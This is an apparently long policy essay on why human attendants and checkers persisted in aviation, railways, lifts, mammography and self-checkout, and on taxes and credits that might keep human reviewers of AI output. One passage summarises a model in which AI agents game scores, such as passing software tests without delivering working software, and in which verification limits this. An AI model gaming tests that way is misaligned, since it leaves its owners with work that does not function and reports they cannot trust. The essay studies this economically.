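In some older industries, a law or a union contract fixed how many people had to watch a machine, so the history of those jobs is easier to trace. Safety rules, union agreements and the reliability of the machines explain most of why the jobs lasted or disappeared. Tax hardly appears in the record, and the payroll taxes of the time were mostly too small to matter much.

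| Attendant | Who paid | What kept the post | What removed or threatens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Airlines | A weight rule, then union contracts | Simpler cockpits, wage costs, a new workload test |
| Railway fireman | Railways | A union agreement | Diesel engines, wage costs, arbitration |
| Lift operator | Building owners | Manual controls, passengers' unease | Automatic controls, wage costs, strikes |
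| Second mammogram reader | Mostly public health services | Better detection, programme rules | AI, a shortage of radiologists |
| Self-checkout attendant | Shops | Theft, age checks, local laws | Wage costs |

### Flight engineers

A flight engineer sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. In 1981 President Reagan appointed three experts to decide whether new airliners needed a third person in the cockpit. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the argument back 50 years.

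In 1948, after a series of accidents involving four-engined airliners, the US government required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. Pilots and engineers wanted a third crew member to help with heavier traffic and more complicated aircraft. The airlines replied that the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields, no longer arose on domestic routes. Because the rule was based on weight, it required a third crew member in the first American jet airliners regardless of cockpit design.

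In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Union contracts then kept a third crew member on some of these planes, as the weight limit had done. In 1970 arbitrators required United Air Lines to carry a third crew member on its 737s for the length of the next contract, and three other airlines accepted the same arrangement. A year later another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two, citing its light traffic and fair weather. When Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike. The dispute lasted until 1979, when a presidential board settled it in the airline's favour. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United kept three-person crews on its 737s until 1981, 13 years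 after it received the first one.

By 1980, aircraft with two-person crews made 42 percent of US scheduled passenger departures, so McLucas and colleagues could compare accident rates.

| US passenger jets, 1971 to 1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

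Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. The task force concluded that neither crew size was safer than the other.

In near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid, the third person was the first to see the other aircraft 37 percent of the time. Voluntary reports also suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. But any benefit was too small to show up in the accident figures, and the task force found that safety did not justify adding a third person to the new airliners. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the Boeing 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat, but the aircraft entered service with two pilots.

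The unions had a financial interest in keeping the third crew member, and the airlines had one in removing that position. McLucas and colleagues still thought both sides were sincere about safety. They noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the pilots' union ALPA, defends the union's old position as a precaution until testing had proved the two-person crew safe.

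### The second pilot

The same argument is now being made about the second pilot. From 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied whether one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other rested. It concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checks. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted further research and new technology before going ahead.

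In 1981 the task force found no reliable difference in safety between two-person and three-person crews, and took this as a reason not to require a third crew member. It had much better evidence than EASA had in 2025, because jets with two-person crews had already made more than 19 million departures. No airline flies large passenger jets with one pilot, so EASA had no comparable record to use. It could not show that one pilot was as safe as two, which it treated as a reason to keep the second.

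Proving that flights with one pilot are as safe as flights with two would take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that a second pilot adds $500 to the cost of a flight and a crash costs $1 billion. The second pilot is worth the money if they prevent one crash in 2 million flights. A trial with 1,000 single-pilot flights a day would need more than five years just to reach 2 million flights. A regulator that demands proof of equal safety will therefore keep requiring a human attendant for a long time wherever accidents are rare and very costly.

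### Railway firemen

A fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and watched for signals on the far side of the track. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, so the fireman was left with only the lookout and some odd jobs. A 1937 agreement with the firemen's union still kept a fireman on most American diesels, at the railways' expense.

By 1959 the railways were campaigning against the practice as "featherbedding", meaning pay for unnecessary work. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish about 90 percent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. Long-serving firemen could stay, so many of the posts disappeared only as people retired or moved to other jobs. The two sides didn't reach a final settlement until 1972, more than a decade after steam had gone from American main lines.

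Freight crews kept shrinking, and most American freight trains now have two people, an engineer who drives and a conductor. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two on most trains, with exceptions. When it first proposed such a rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. Regulators also kept the second pilot without being able to measure the effect on accidents.

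### Lift operators

Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but large office buildings employed operators for another half-century, usually one per car per shift. The operator worked the doors, stopped the car level with the floor and answered calls, while a dispatcher on the ground floor coordinated the cars. Many passengers were also uneasy about riding without an operator.

In 1945 a strike by lift operators and other building workers closed much of New York's office district for several days, which gave owners a reason besides wages to do without operators. From 1950, new control systems could run a group of lifts automatically. Safety devices already prevented a car from moving with its doors open, and manufacturers added telephones and prominent stop buttons to reassure passengers. Owners converted their buildings over the next two decades or so. The economist James Bessen counts lift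 operator as the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated by 2010.

Lift operators had unions too, but they had to deal with thousands of separate building owners. No national rule comparable to the 80,000-pound limit protected the operators, and a stuck lift does much less harm than an air crash.

### Two people reading each mammogram

Breast screening provides the best evidence on second checkers, because clinics eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, and disagreements are usually settled by discussion or arbitration. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

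The United States tried to improve on a single radiologist's reading by adding software. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare began paying more when they used it, and by 2008 they used it for 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the extra payment to a shortage of radiologists caused by low fees for reading mammograms.

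Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, tested whether the software helped. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009, then used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
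| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Accuracy did not improve on any of these measures. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup. They mention an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if CAD had not marked it. On the most optimistic view, the software would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

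By then CAD cost more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* adapts a commentary in which the physician Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering it. A year after the study, over 92 percent of US facilities with digital mammography still used CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* Medicare paid for using the software whether or not it found anything. These payments spread CAD to nearly every clinic without making the readings more accurate. CAD is a machine checking people rather than the reverse, but it is the clearest case here of public money changing how much checking took place.

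British researchers instead tested CAD as a replacement for one of two human readers. In a large trial described in *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers, but the UK programme kept two.

### AI as the second reader

Today's AI systems are much better than CAD, and several countries are using or testing them to do part of the second reader's work. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, with almost 106,000 women. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent with two radiologists working without it,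 while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not appreciably worse.

The table sets MASAI beside a Danish programme that uses AI routinely and two British studies.

| | AI's role | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Reduction in human reading |
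|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | 6.4 and 5.0 | 44% |
| Denmark, routine use | Supports the readers and reduces double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 | 33.5% |
| GEMINI, Scotland | Second reader for most clear cases, plus an extra check | 10.7 and 9.7 | Up to 31% |
| NHS study, London | Replaces the second reader | 7.8 and 7.6 | About 40% of reading time |

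The Danish figures, from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, don't come from a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed. The London difference in cancers found was not significant. If a reading takes about a minute, two radiologists need a combined 33 hours or so to read 1,000 women's mammograms. With results like MASAI's, screening would save about 15 of those hours and find 1.4 more cancers.

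Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested more directly whether AI could replace a radiologist. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists (*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*). AI alone found 2 percent fewer than the two radiologists (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*), a difference small enough to be chance. Programmes are nevertheless removing some second readings and keeping the first.

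The London study shows that people can discard some of what a better machine finds. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, reran past screenings of 45,602 women with Google's AI in place of the second reader, and had pairs of human readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. The AI or the first reader flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8 percent remained flagged after arbitration. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. They often had good reason, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check.

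Extra arbitration also offset some of the time saved. Cases needing it rose by 22 percent at one centre, which already arbitrated every case that a reader wanted to recall, and by 142 percent at the other, which arbitrated only disagreements.

Technical faults are another reason to keep people available. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which ran within a working Scottish screening service. A coding error kept 29 percent of women's images from reaching the AI, and the AI's exclusion rules ruled out about a tenth of those it did receive. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom human readers had cleared. Human reviewers then rechecked these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. Nearly two thirds of these reviews took 30 seconds or less.

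The main pressure to remove the second reader is a shortage of radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the UK shortfall at 30 percent, and it is forecast to reach 40 percent by 2028. Rules still matter, since the German programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Sweden, many regions have begun using AI, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. England is still testing it in a £10 million programme that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that AI won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

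### Self-checkout attendants

At self-checkout, customers scan their own items while an employee watches several machines, approves age-restricted sales and looks out for theft. Shops decided how many employees to assign there until local governments began to intervene.

In September 2025, Long Beach, California, started requiring one employee for every three self-checkouts in grocery shops and pharmacies. The employee may not have other tasks that interfere with watching the self-checkouts (California Employment Law Report, *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout*, 2025). Penalties start at $100 per employee per day and rise to $1,000, and both customers and employees can sue. The city said it wanted to reduce theft and improve service (Kiosk Marketplace, *Long Beach mandates staffing for self-checkout stations*, 2025). *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) reports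 that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana followed with almost identical rules in 2026, and that the grocery workers' union, UFCW, has led the campaign.

Rhode Island passed the first statewide law on self-checkouts in June 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, requires grocery shops to open one staffed till for every three self-checkouts between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Employees watching self-checkouts must have no other duties, but the Act doesn't require shops to assign anyone to watch them. The Act mainly protects cashiers, as its sponsors said. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026) quotes Representative Megan Cotter calling it "a jobs issue", and the governor also speaks of protecting jobs.

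The fine may be too small to make shops keep to the ratio. After a first warning, it equals four hours of the highest hourly wage for clerks, up to $500 a day. At $20 an hour that is $80, while staffing one till for 12 hours costs $240 in wages and about $18 in payroll tax. A shop would save money by paying the fine, even though the fine isn't deductible. A shop still breaking the rule 30 days after being notified also violates the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which is a stronger deterrent.

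No one yet knows whether these laws reduce theft. Rhode Island's law sets no target for theft, scanning errors or waiting times, so a shop complies by opening tills.

### Looking for an effect of tax

Tax comes up once in the self-checkout debate, where UFCW (2026) said the Rhode Island law would help the state recoup millions in tax revenue. This claim concerns an effect of losing cashiers and is not evidence that taxes led shops to replace them.

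In aviation, the task force's 50-year chronology of rules, arbitrations and strikes doesn't mention tax. An airline could claim the same tax breaks on a 737 whether two or three people flew it. It did owe payroll tax on the third person, but the amount was small. When the weight rule began in 1948, an employer paid Social Security tax of 1 percent on the first $3,000 of a worker's annual pay, or at most $30. In 1981 the employer's tax, by then including Medicare, was 6.65 percent of the first $29,700, or at most $1,975. For a flight engineer on an illustrative $50,000, that was about 4 percent of pay. The Social Security rate on lift operators' wages rose from 1.5 percent in 1950 to 3 percent in 1960, while owners were eliminating the job entirely.

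A tax effect would be most likely on railways. US railways pay into a separate pension system, which in recent years has charged employers 13.1 percent of wages, up to a ceiling, on top of the usual 7.65 percent payroll tax. For a conductor who earns less than the ceiling, the two taxes make up about 17 percent of the combined cost of wages and payroll taxes. They give a railway more reason to cut its crews than most employers have, but most of the saving from cutting a job is still the wage.

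Sweden and Denmark have both used AI to cut human reading in breast screening by a third or more, although employer contributions add about 31 percent to wages in Sweden and less than 1 percent in Denmark. This is a rough comparison of only two countries, but it suggests that a shortage of radiologists explains the cuts better than payroll tax does.

None of this rules out a small effect, because payroll tax was part of the labour costs that airlines and railways complained about, and none of these studies or official reports separates it from wages.

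### Posts that outlasted their usefulness

The third person on United's 737s, the fireman on diesel freight trains and CAD in American clinics all lasted for years after the case for them weakened. In each case, a contract or payment depended on the checker being there rather than on what the checker found. The FAA's 1965 workload test instead allowed crews to shrink as cockpits improved, but a measure of workload is easier to dispute than a count of the people in a cockpit.

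There is surprisingly little evidence that fear of being sued kept humans in these jobs. When McLucas and colleagues explain why airlines would not want unsafe crews, they mention accidents, lost public confidence and lost revenue, but not lawsuits. Long Beach used liability differently, by letting people sue a shop for not having an attendant even if nothing had gone wrong.

Poor records also helped preserve posts. Screening programmes can check their readers against later diagnoses, but the aviation task force had no comparable check. It reviewed the files on 74 crew-related accidents and found that investigators had recorded what happened in detail but had never considered whether crew size was a cause.

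## Which taxes or credits could make human oversight cheaper?

A government has a reason to pay for human review when a firm's mistakes hurt people outside the firm. In the earlier example with a 1 percent error rate, the firm drops a $3.23 review because it saves the firm only $2.40, but society ends up 37 cents worse off per case because each error also costs a supplier $200. A tax or credit can make the review worth keeping for the firm by making review cheaper or unreviewed AI more expensive. Most of the AI taxes now before Congress would do neither.

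### Do firms buy too little checking?

In Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing capacity, firms don't always check too little, even though the supplier's $200 makes that seem obvious. The agents divert capacity to raise a score that their owners don't value, for example by passing software tests without delivering working software, and verification makes that score harder to earn.

When all firms verify more without cutting AI capacity, wages rise, which makes the extra verification less profitable than each firm expected. If diversion posed no risk to others, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. When the model includes the risk of an economy-wide loss, extra verification also reduces that risk, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

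People gain if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same, while the agents divert less and the shared loss becomes less likely. Pinter proves this only for small shifts from what firms would choose on their own. The result also requires that the agents already divert some capacity, and that the risk they create doesn't encourage so much further diversion that it becomes self-reinforcing.

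A credit for checking, paid out of general taxation, adds verification without reducing AI capacity, so it isn't guaranteed to help in the model. A charge on AI that pays for verification is closer to the shift from capacity to verification that does help, but its effect depends on which AI the government charges. In Pinter's two-sector example, AI agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. A small charge on capacity in the first sector makes people better off, but the same charge in the second makes them worse off. This is because the second sector's output makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and valuable, which draws the first sector's AI back to useful work. An equal charge on both sectors, at about a tenth of the cost of installing more capacity, still helps, but it raises consumption by only 0.047 percent.

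The model does not include human reviewers. Its example of verification is hidden software tests, which a computer can run, so a government that followed the model might pay for better tests without funding any human review.

### Lost customers instead of missed errors

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for an automation tax because of a different harm. Workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less, and other firms lose those sales. A firm that automates a task bears only its own share of the lost spending. With N firms and a loss of ℓ for each automated task, the firm bears ℓ ÷ N, so the tax that makes it count the rest is

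ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N)

If automating a task removes $10 of spending and five firms share the market, the firm bears $2 and the tax should be $8.

This tax would protect a reviewer who catches no errors as much as one who catches 60 percent, because both spend their pay. It would also penalise a firm that replaced a data entry clerk with AI and a part-time reviewer. The argument may justify protecting jobs, but it has nothing to do with safety. Falk and Tsoukalas also note that the government would have to observe how much each firm automates, which may become easier as firms leave records of the AI they buy.

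*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about taxing AI today. In its model, the best policy at first is to subsidise both AI and cognitive work. A tax on AI becomes worthwhile once AI has lowered cognitive workers' wages so far that they consider switching to manual jobs, and from then on the government should subsidise manual work. Checking invoices is cognitive work, so reviewers would be subsidised at first but lose the subsidy just as AI became good enough to replace them. AI makes no errors in this model either.

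### What each instrument does to the choice

The table shows how five policies would change the cost of handling one invoice, assuming the AI system costs $1.00 per invoice, hardware makes up half of that cost, and suppliers pass on taxes and tax breaks in full.

| Policy | AI plus reviewer | AI alone | Change in favour of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No employer payroll tax on reviewers' pay | 23¢ cheaper | No change | 23¢ |
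| Credit for one third of review costs | $1.08 cheaper | No change | $1.08 |
| Immediate write-off only for AI with human review | No change | 1.4¢ dearer | 1.4¢ |
| $1.08 charge per AI case, refunded if a person reviews it | No change | $1.08 dearer | $1.08 |
| 10 percent tax on AI use | 10¢ dearer | 10¢ dearer | None |

Payroll tax relief would lower the cost of a review to $3.00, but at a 1 percent error rate the firm would still lose 60 cents per case by keeping the reviewer.

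The credit of one third is no accident. It makes the firm review exactly the cases where review is worthwhile for society, which happens when

credit rate = loss to others ÷ total loss

Here that is $200 ÷ $600. The wage, the catch rate and the AI's error rate cancel out, so a tax authority wouldn't need to know them to set the credit rate. It would need to know how much of the harm falls on outsiders, which differs a lot between an overpaid invoice and a wrongly rejected job applicant. With the credit, a review costs the firm $2.15, and the firm keeps the reviewer until the AI's error rate falls below 0.90 percent. If AI errors halve every year, the credit keeps the reviewer in place about seven months longer, compared with 39 days for payroll tax relief.

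Making the write-off conditional on human review would be a weak incentive because the write-off is worth so little. A firm that buys a $10,000 server would lose $230 if it stopped reviewing. After adjusting for income tax, that covers the 83-cent shortfall on about 350 reviews. A busy firm could process that many invoices in a day, and the server lasts for years.

A general automation tax, such as the one of about 10 percent that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, would miss a firm that drops its human reviewer and buys nothing as a replacement, because there is no new machine to tax. If the firm instead buys a ten-cent AI checker, it owes one cent, so the tax does more to discourage the firm from having any check than to encourage it to keep a person.

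### The cost to the treasury of one more review

Most of the money in a credit for human review would go to firms that would have reviewed anyway. Suppose a firm has 4,000 cases, with AI error rates spread evenly between 0 and 4 percent. Each error that gets through costs the firm $400 and others $200. Assume the reviewers would otherwise do other work under the same payroll tax. The table excludes income tax.

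| Policy | Review pays above an error rate of | Cases reviewed | Extra reviews | Effect on the treasury | Per extra review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 2,654 | – | – | – |
| No employer payroll tax on reviewers | 1.25% | 2,750 | 96 | Costs $631 | Costs $6.60 |
| Credit for one third of review costs | 0.90% | 3,103 | 449 | Costs $3,340 | Costs $7.45 |
| $1.08 charge, refunded after review | 0.90% | 3,103 | 449 | Raises $966 | Raises $2.15 |
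| 10 percent tax on AI use | 1.35% | 2,654 | 0 | Raises $400 | – |

Under both subsidies, the treasury spends more than twice the price of each extra review. Firms receive that money, so it isn't wasted in itself, but taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. Each of the 449 extra reviews costs $3.23 and prevents an average of $4.04 in losses, a gain of 81 cents. Since each one takes $7.45 of public money, the credit is worthwhile only if raising a dollar costs the economy less than about 11 cents beyond the dollar itself. That limit depends on the spread of error rates and would be higher if more cases were close to break-even.

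Governments often pay only for spending above last year's level, to avoid subsidizing what firms would have spent anyway. This works poorly for human review because firms are likely to cut it as AI improves. If a credit persuaded a firm to cut its spending on review by a tenth instead of half, the firm would still be below last year's level and receive nothing.

The refunded charge produces as many reviews as the credit, but firms that don't review pay for it instead of the treasury. However, the charge is largest relative to the harm done when the AI is reliable. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, unreviewed AI costs outsiders an average of 20 cents per case, and the firm would pay $1.08. This resembles Pinter's finding that a charge on well-behaved AI can do harm. The government would also have to define a case. An invoice is easy to count, but a firm whose AI agent takes 200 small actions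 to fix a piece of software could owe the charge once or 200 times.

A subsidy reserved for people may also pay for the wrong kind of checking. Suppose 1 percent of cases contain errors, and a ten-cent AI checker catches half of them. Adding a human review would then prevent an average of $1.20 in losses to the firm and 60 cents in losses to others per case, which together are well below the cost of the review. A one-third credit wouldn't make the review worthwhile for the firm, and a credit large enough to do so would make society poorer. A credit open to all effective checking would avoid this, though much of the money would then go to AI checkers. Either credit would require a way to tell real checks from nominal ones.

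### Taxes on tokens

AI companies usually bill by the token, which makes tokens attractive to tax. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on the provider's bill. A 10 percent surcharge would add ten cents to a dollar's worth of tokens.

A plain token tax raises the cost of having AI read an invoice by the same amount whether or not a person reviews the result, so it doesn't reward human review. It also taxes AI checking, whether a second system checks the first one's work or a single system spends more tokens going over its own answer. An extra cent on a ten-cent check is unlikely to matter to most firms, but it does discourage checking. It also narrows the cost gap between a human check and an AI check by one cent, when the gap is more than $3.

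Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, arguing that taxing it would distort production. Brookings' *Future tax policy* similarly recommends separating final services from productive investment. Under such an exemption, a firm that uses AI to process its invoices would pay no token tax, so the tax would not affect its reviewers. A company running a chatbot for the public might pay the tax whether or not staff check the answers.

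Tax authorities would struggle to measure tokens reliably. A sentence's token count depends on its language and on how the model divides up text, and customers can't easily check the provider's count. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud computing companies first estimate the count from outside the model, then apply a standard rate if that fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. None of these methods would show whether a person had reviewed the output, so a refund for reviewed cases would require the customer to keep separate records.

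### Credits for safety research and training

Faivre and Cen point out that using the tax system is politically attractive because Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills can need a larger one to overcome obstruction in the Senate. Several proposals use tax credits to promote safer AI or better-trained workers.

In their law review article *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public research. An earlier draft, described in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included escalating tax penalties for developers that didn't comply. The customer incentive comes closest to helping a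 firm that uses AI, but it rewards the firm for buying a secure product, not for having a person check the output.

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to put a safety credit in that year's tax bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The 2025 tax act did not include it. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets the credit at 25 percent of qualifying research spending. Developers would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy that covers human oversight. The credit would expire after ten years.

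It is unclear how much this 25 percent credit would save a developer. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. The credit is 25 percent of the research, or $10 million, which the article describes as income the developer would not pay tax on. At the 21 percent corporate rate, that would save $2.1 million, whereas a normal tax credit would save the full $10 million. Haykel limits the credit to developers of the most advanced models and suggests that those making losses could receive it as a payment or sell it.

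Firms that only use AI would get nothing from the credit, and ordinary checking isn't research. The credit could still help reviewers indirectly, because it covers research on how people and AI work together. If that research produced a screen layout that cut a four-minute review to three minutes without lowering the catch rate, each review would cost 81 cents less, compared with 23 cents less under payroll tax relief.

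The AI Workforce Training Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in March 2026, would give employers a credit for teaching staff to use, manage and build AI systems. According to MeriTalk, the credit would cover 30 percent of training costs, including wages during training, up to $2,500 per worker a year. A firm that sent a reviewer earning $45 an hour on a 40-hour, $2,000 course could claim about $1,140, leaving out payroll tax. Spread over a full-time year of checking, that is less than four cents per review.

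The training could matter more than the credit. At a 1 percent error rate, raising the reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 66 percent would save the firm another 24 cents per review, about twice the training's cost per review before any credit. But the Act would pay as much for a course on writing prompts as for one on spotting an AI system's mistakes, and it would pay nothing once the reviewer returned to work.

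ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Sam Liccardo would give companies tax credits for training and hiring workers to support AI, and would expand training partnerships with colleges. A hiring credit could make a new reviewer cheaper if the job qualified. It would do less to help keep a reviewer the firm is thinking of dropping.

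### Bills that would tax AI

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher (Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Casar 2026; Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026)).

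One clause of the bill does depend on how firms use AI. A company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A firm would apparently owe nothing if it kept all its staff and added AI to help them, but it would owe tax if it dismissed its reviewers. However, a firm that replaced ten clerks with AI and two careful reviewers would also owe tax, because it would have reduced its workforce costs too. A firm could also avoid this test by renting a model, since the supplier then pays the tax whether or not the firm cuts workforce costs.

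In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, the bill's sponsor answers the objection that taxing a business input is less efficient than taxing profits. The sponsor argues that a direct tax on AI raises more money as AI takes more jobs, whereas corporate profits may have little to do with AI. This is a reasonable way to match revenue to unemployment, but it doesn't match the tax to the harm from unchecked errors, which can be large even when unemployment is low.

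Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Horizon Fund. It had no co-sponsors when Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported on it. The bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and the excess profits of AI firms, and start the fund with $30 billion from the Treasury. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks. The fund would also provide grants to help people enter "jobs that rely on human judgment", among other qualities. Reviewing AI might fit that description, but the grants wouldn't lower what an employer pays to keep reviewers.

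A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would deny the immediate write-off for property in data centres that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, unless the building has one of the top two ratings for environmental design (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*). Congress could in principle require human oversight instead of the environmental rating. But a data centre's owner, who controls the building's design, doesn't control whether an indirect customer has a person reading its invoices.

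Senator Ron Wyden published a similar plan in August, which would also deny new data centres several other tax benefits and tax their operators' gross receipts. By October he had turned it into bills that included an excise tax on data centres and help for displaced workers, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026). A 4 percent tax would add four cents to the cost of processing each invoice, with or without a reviewer, if the data centre passed on the full tax and its charges made up the whole $1.00 AI bill.

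None of these federal proposals has become law, and none pays for people to review the output of AI already in use at firms. The closest are the training credit, which pays reviewers' wages while they are in class, and the research credit, which requires a developer to have a policy on human oversight. States have gone further with taxes on data centres. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, but a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not a person checks the results.

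The gap extends beyond bills in Congress. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees to public ownership of AI companies, but none of its headings is a credit or refund for human review. A layoff tax comes closer than most because the employer would pay it for dismissing a reviewer. It would have little effect on a firm that expects to dismiss the reviewer eventually, because waiting only postpones the tax. At 7 percent interest, postponing a $5,000 tax for a year is worth $350, or about one cent per review. If AI errors halved every year, the tax would lead the firm to keep the reviewer for two more days. The firm might wait longer if the reviewer was about to retire, because it would owe no tax on a retirement.

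### Cost, complexity and relocation

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers started choosing between taxes before deciding what they wanted to achieve. The criticism is fair if the aim is oversight, because a tax can raise a lot of money from AI without changing what a reviewer costs.

Lautz and colleagues estimate that the Warner bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. Before that adjustment, the bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose a small amount each year from 2034, because firms still get the deductions later. A one-third credit would cost about $33,600 a year for each full-time reviewer in the worked example. At that rate, $29.9 billion would fund the credit for about 89,000 reviewers for ten years, including reviewers whom firms would have kept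 anyway.

Another objection to gross receipts taxes is that firms owe them even when they make little profit. A 4 percent tax takes 40 percent of the profit of a firm that earns ten cents on each dollar of sales, and a firm that earns two cents owes twice its profit. Lautz and colleagues argue that existing taxes on corporate profits, capital gains and property will capture much of the unusual gain from AI.

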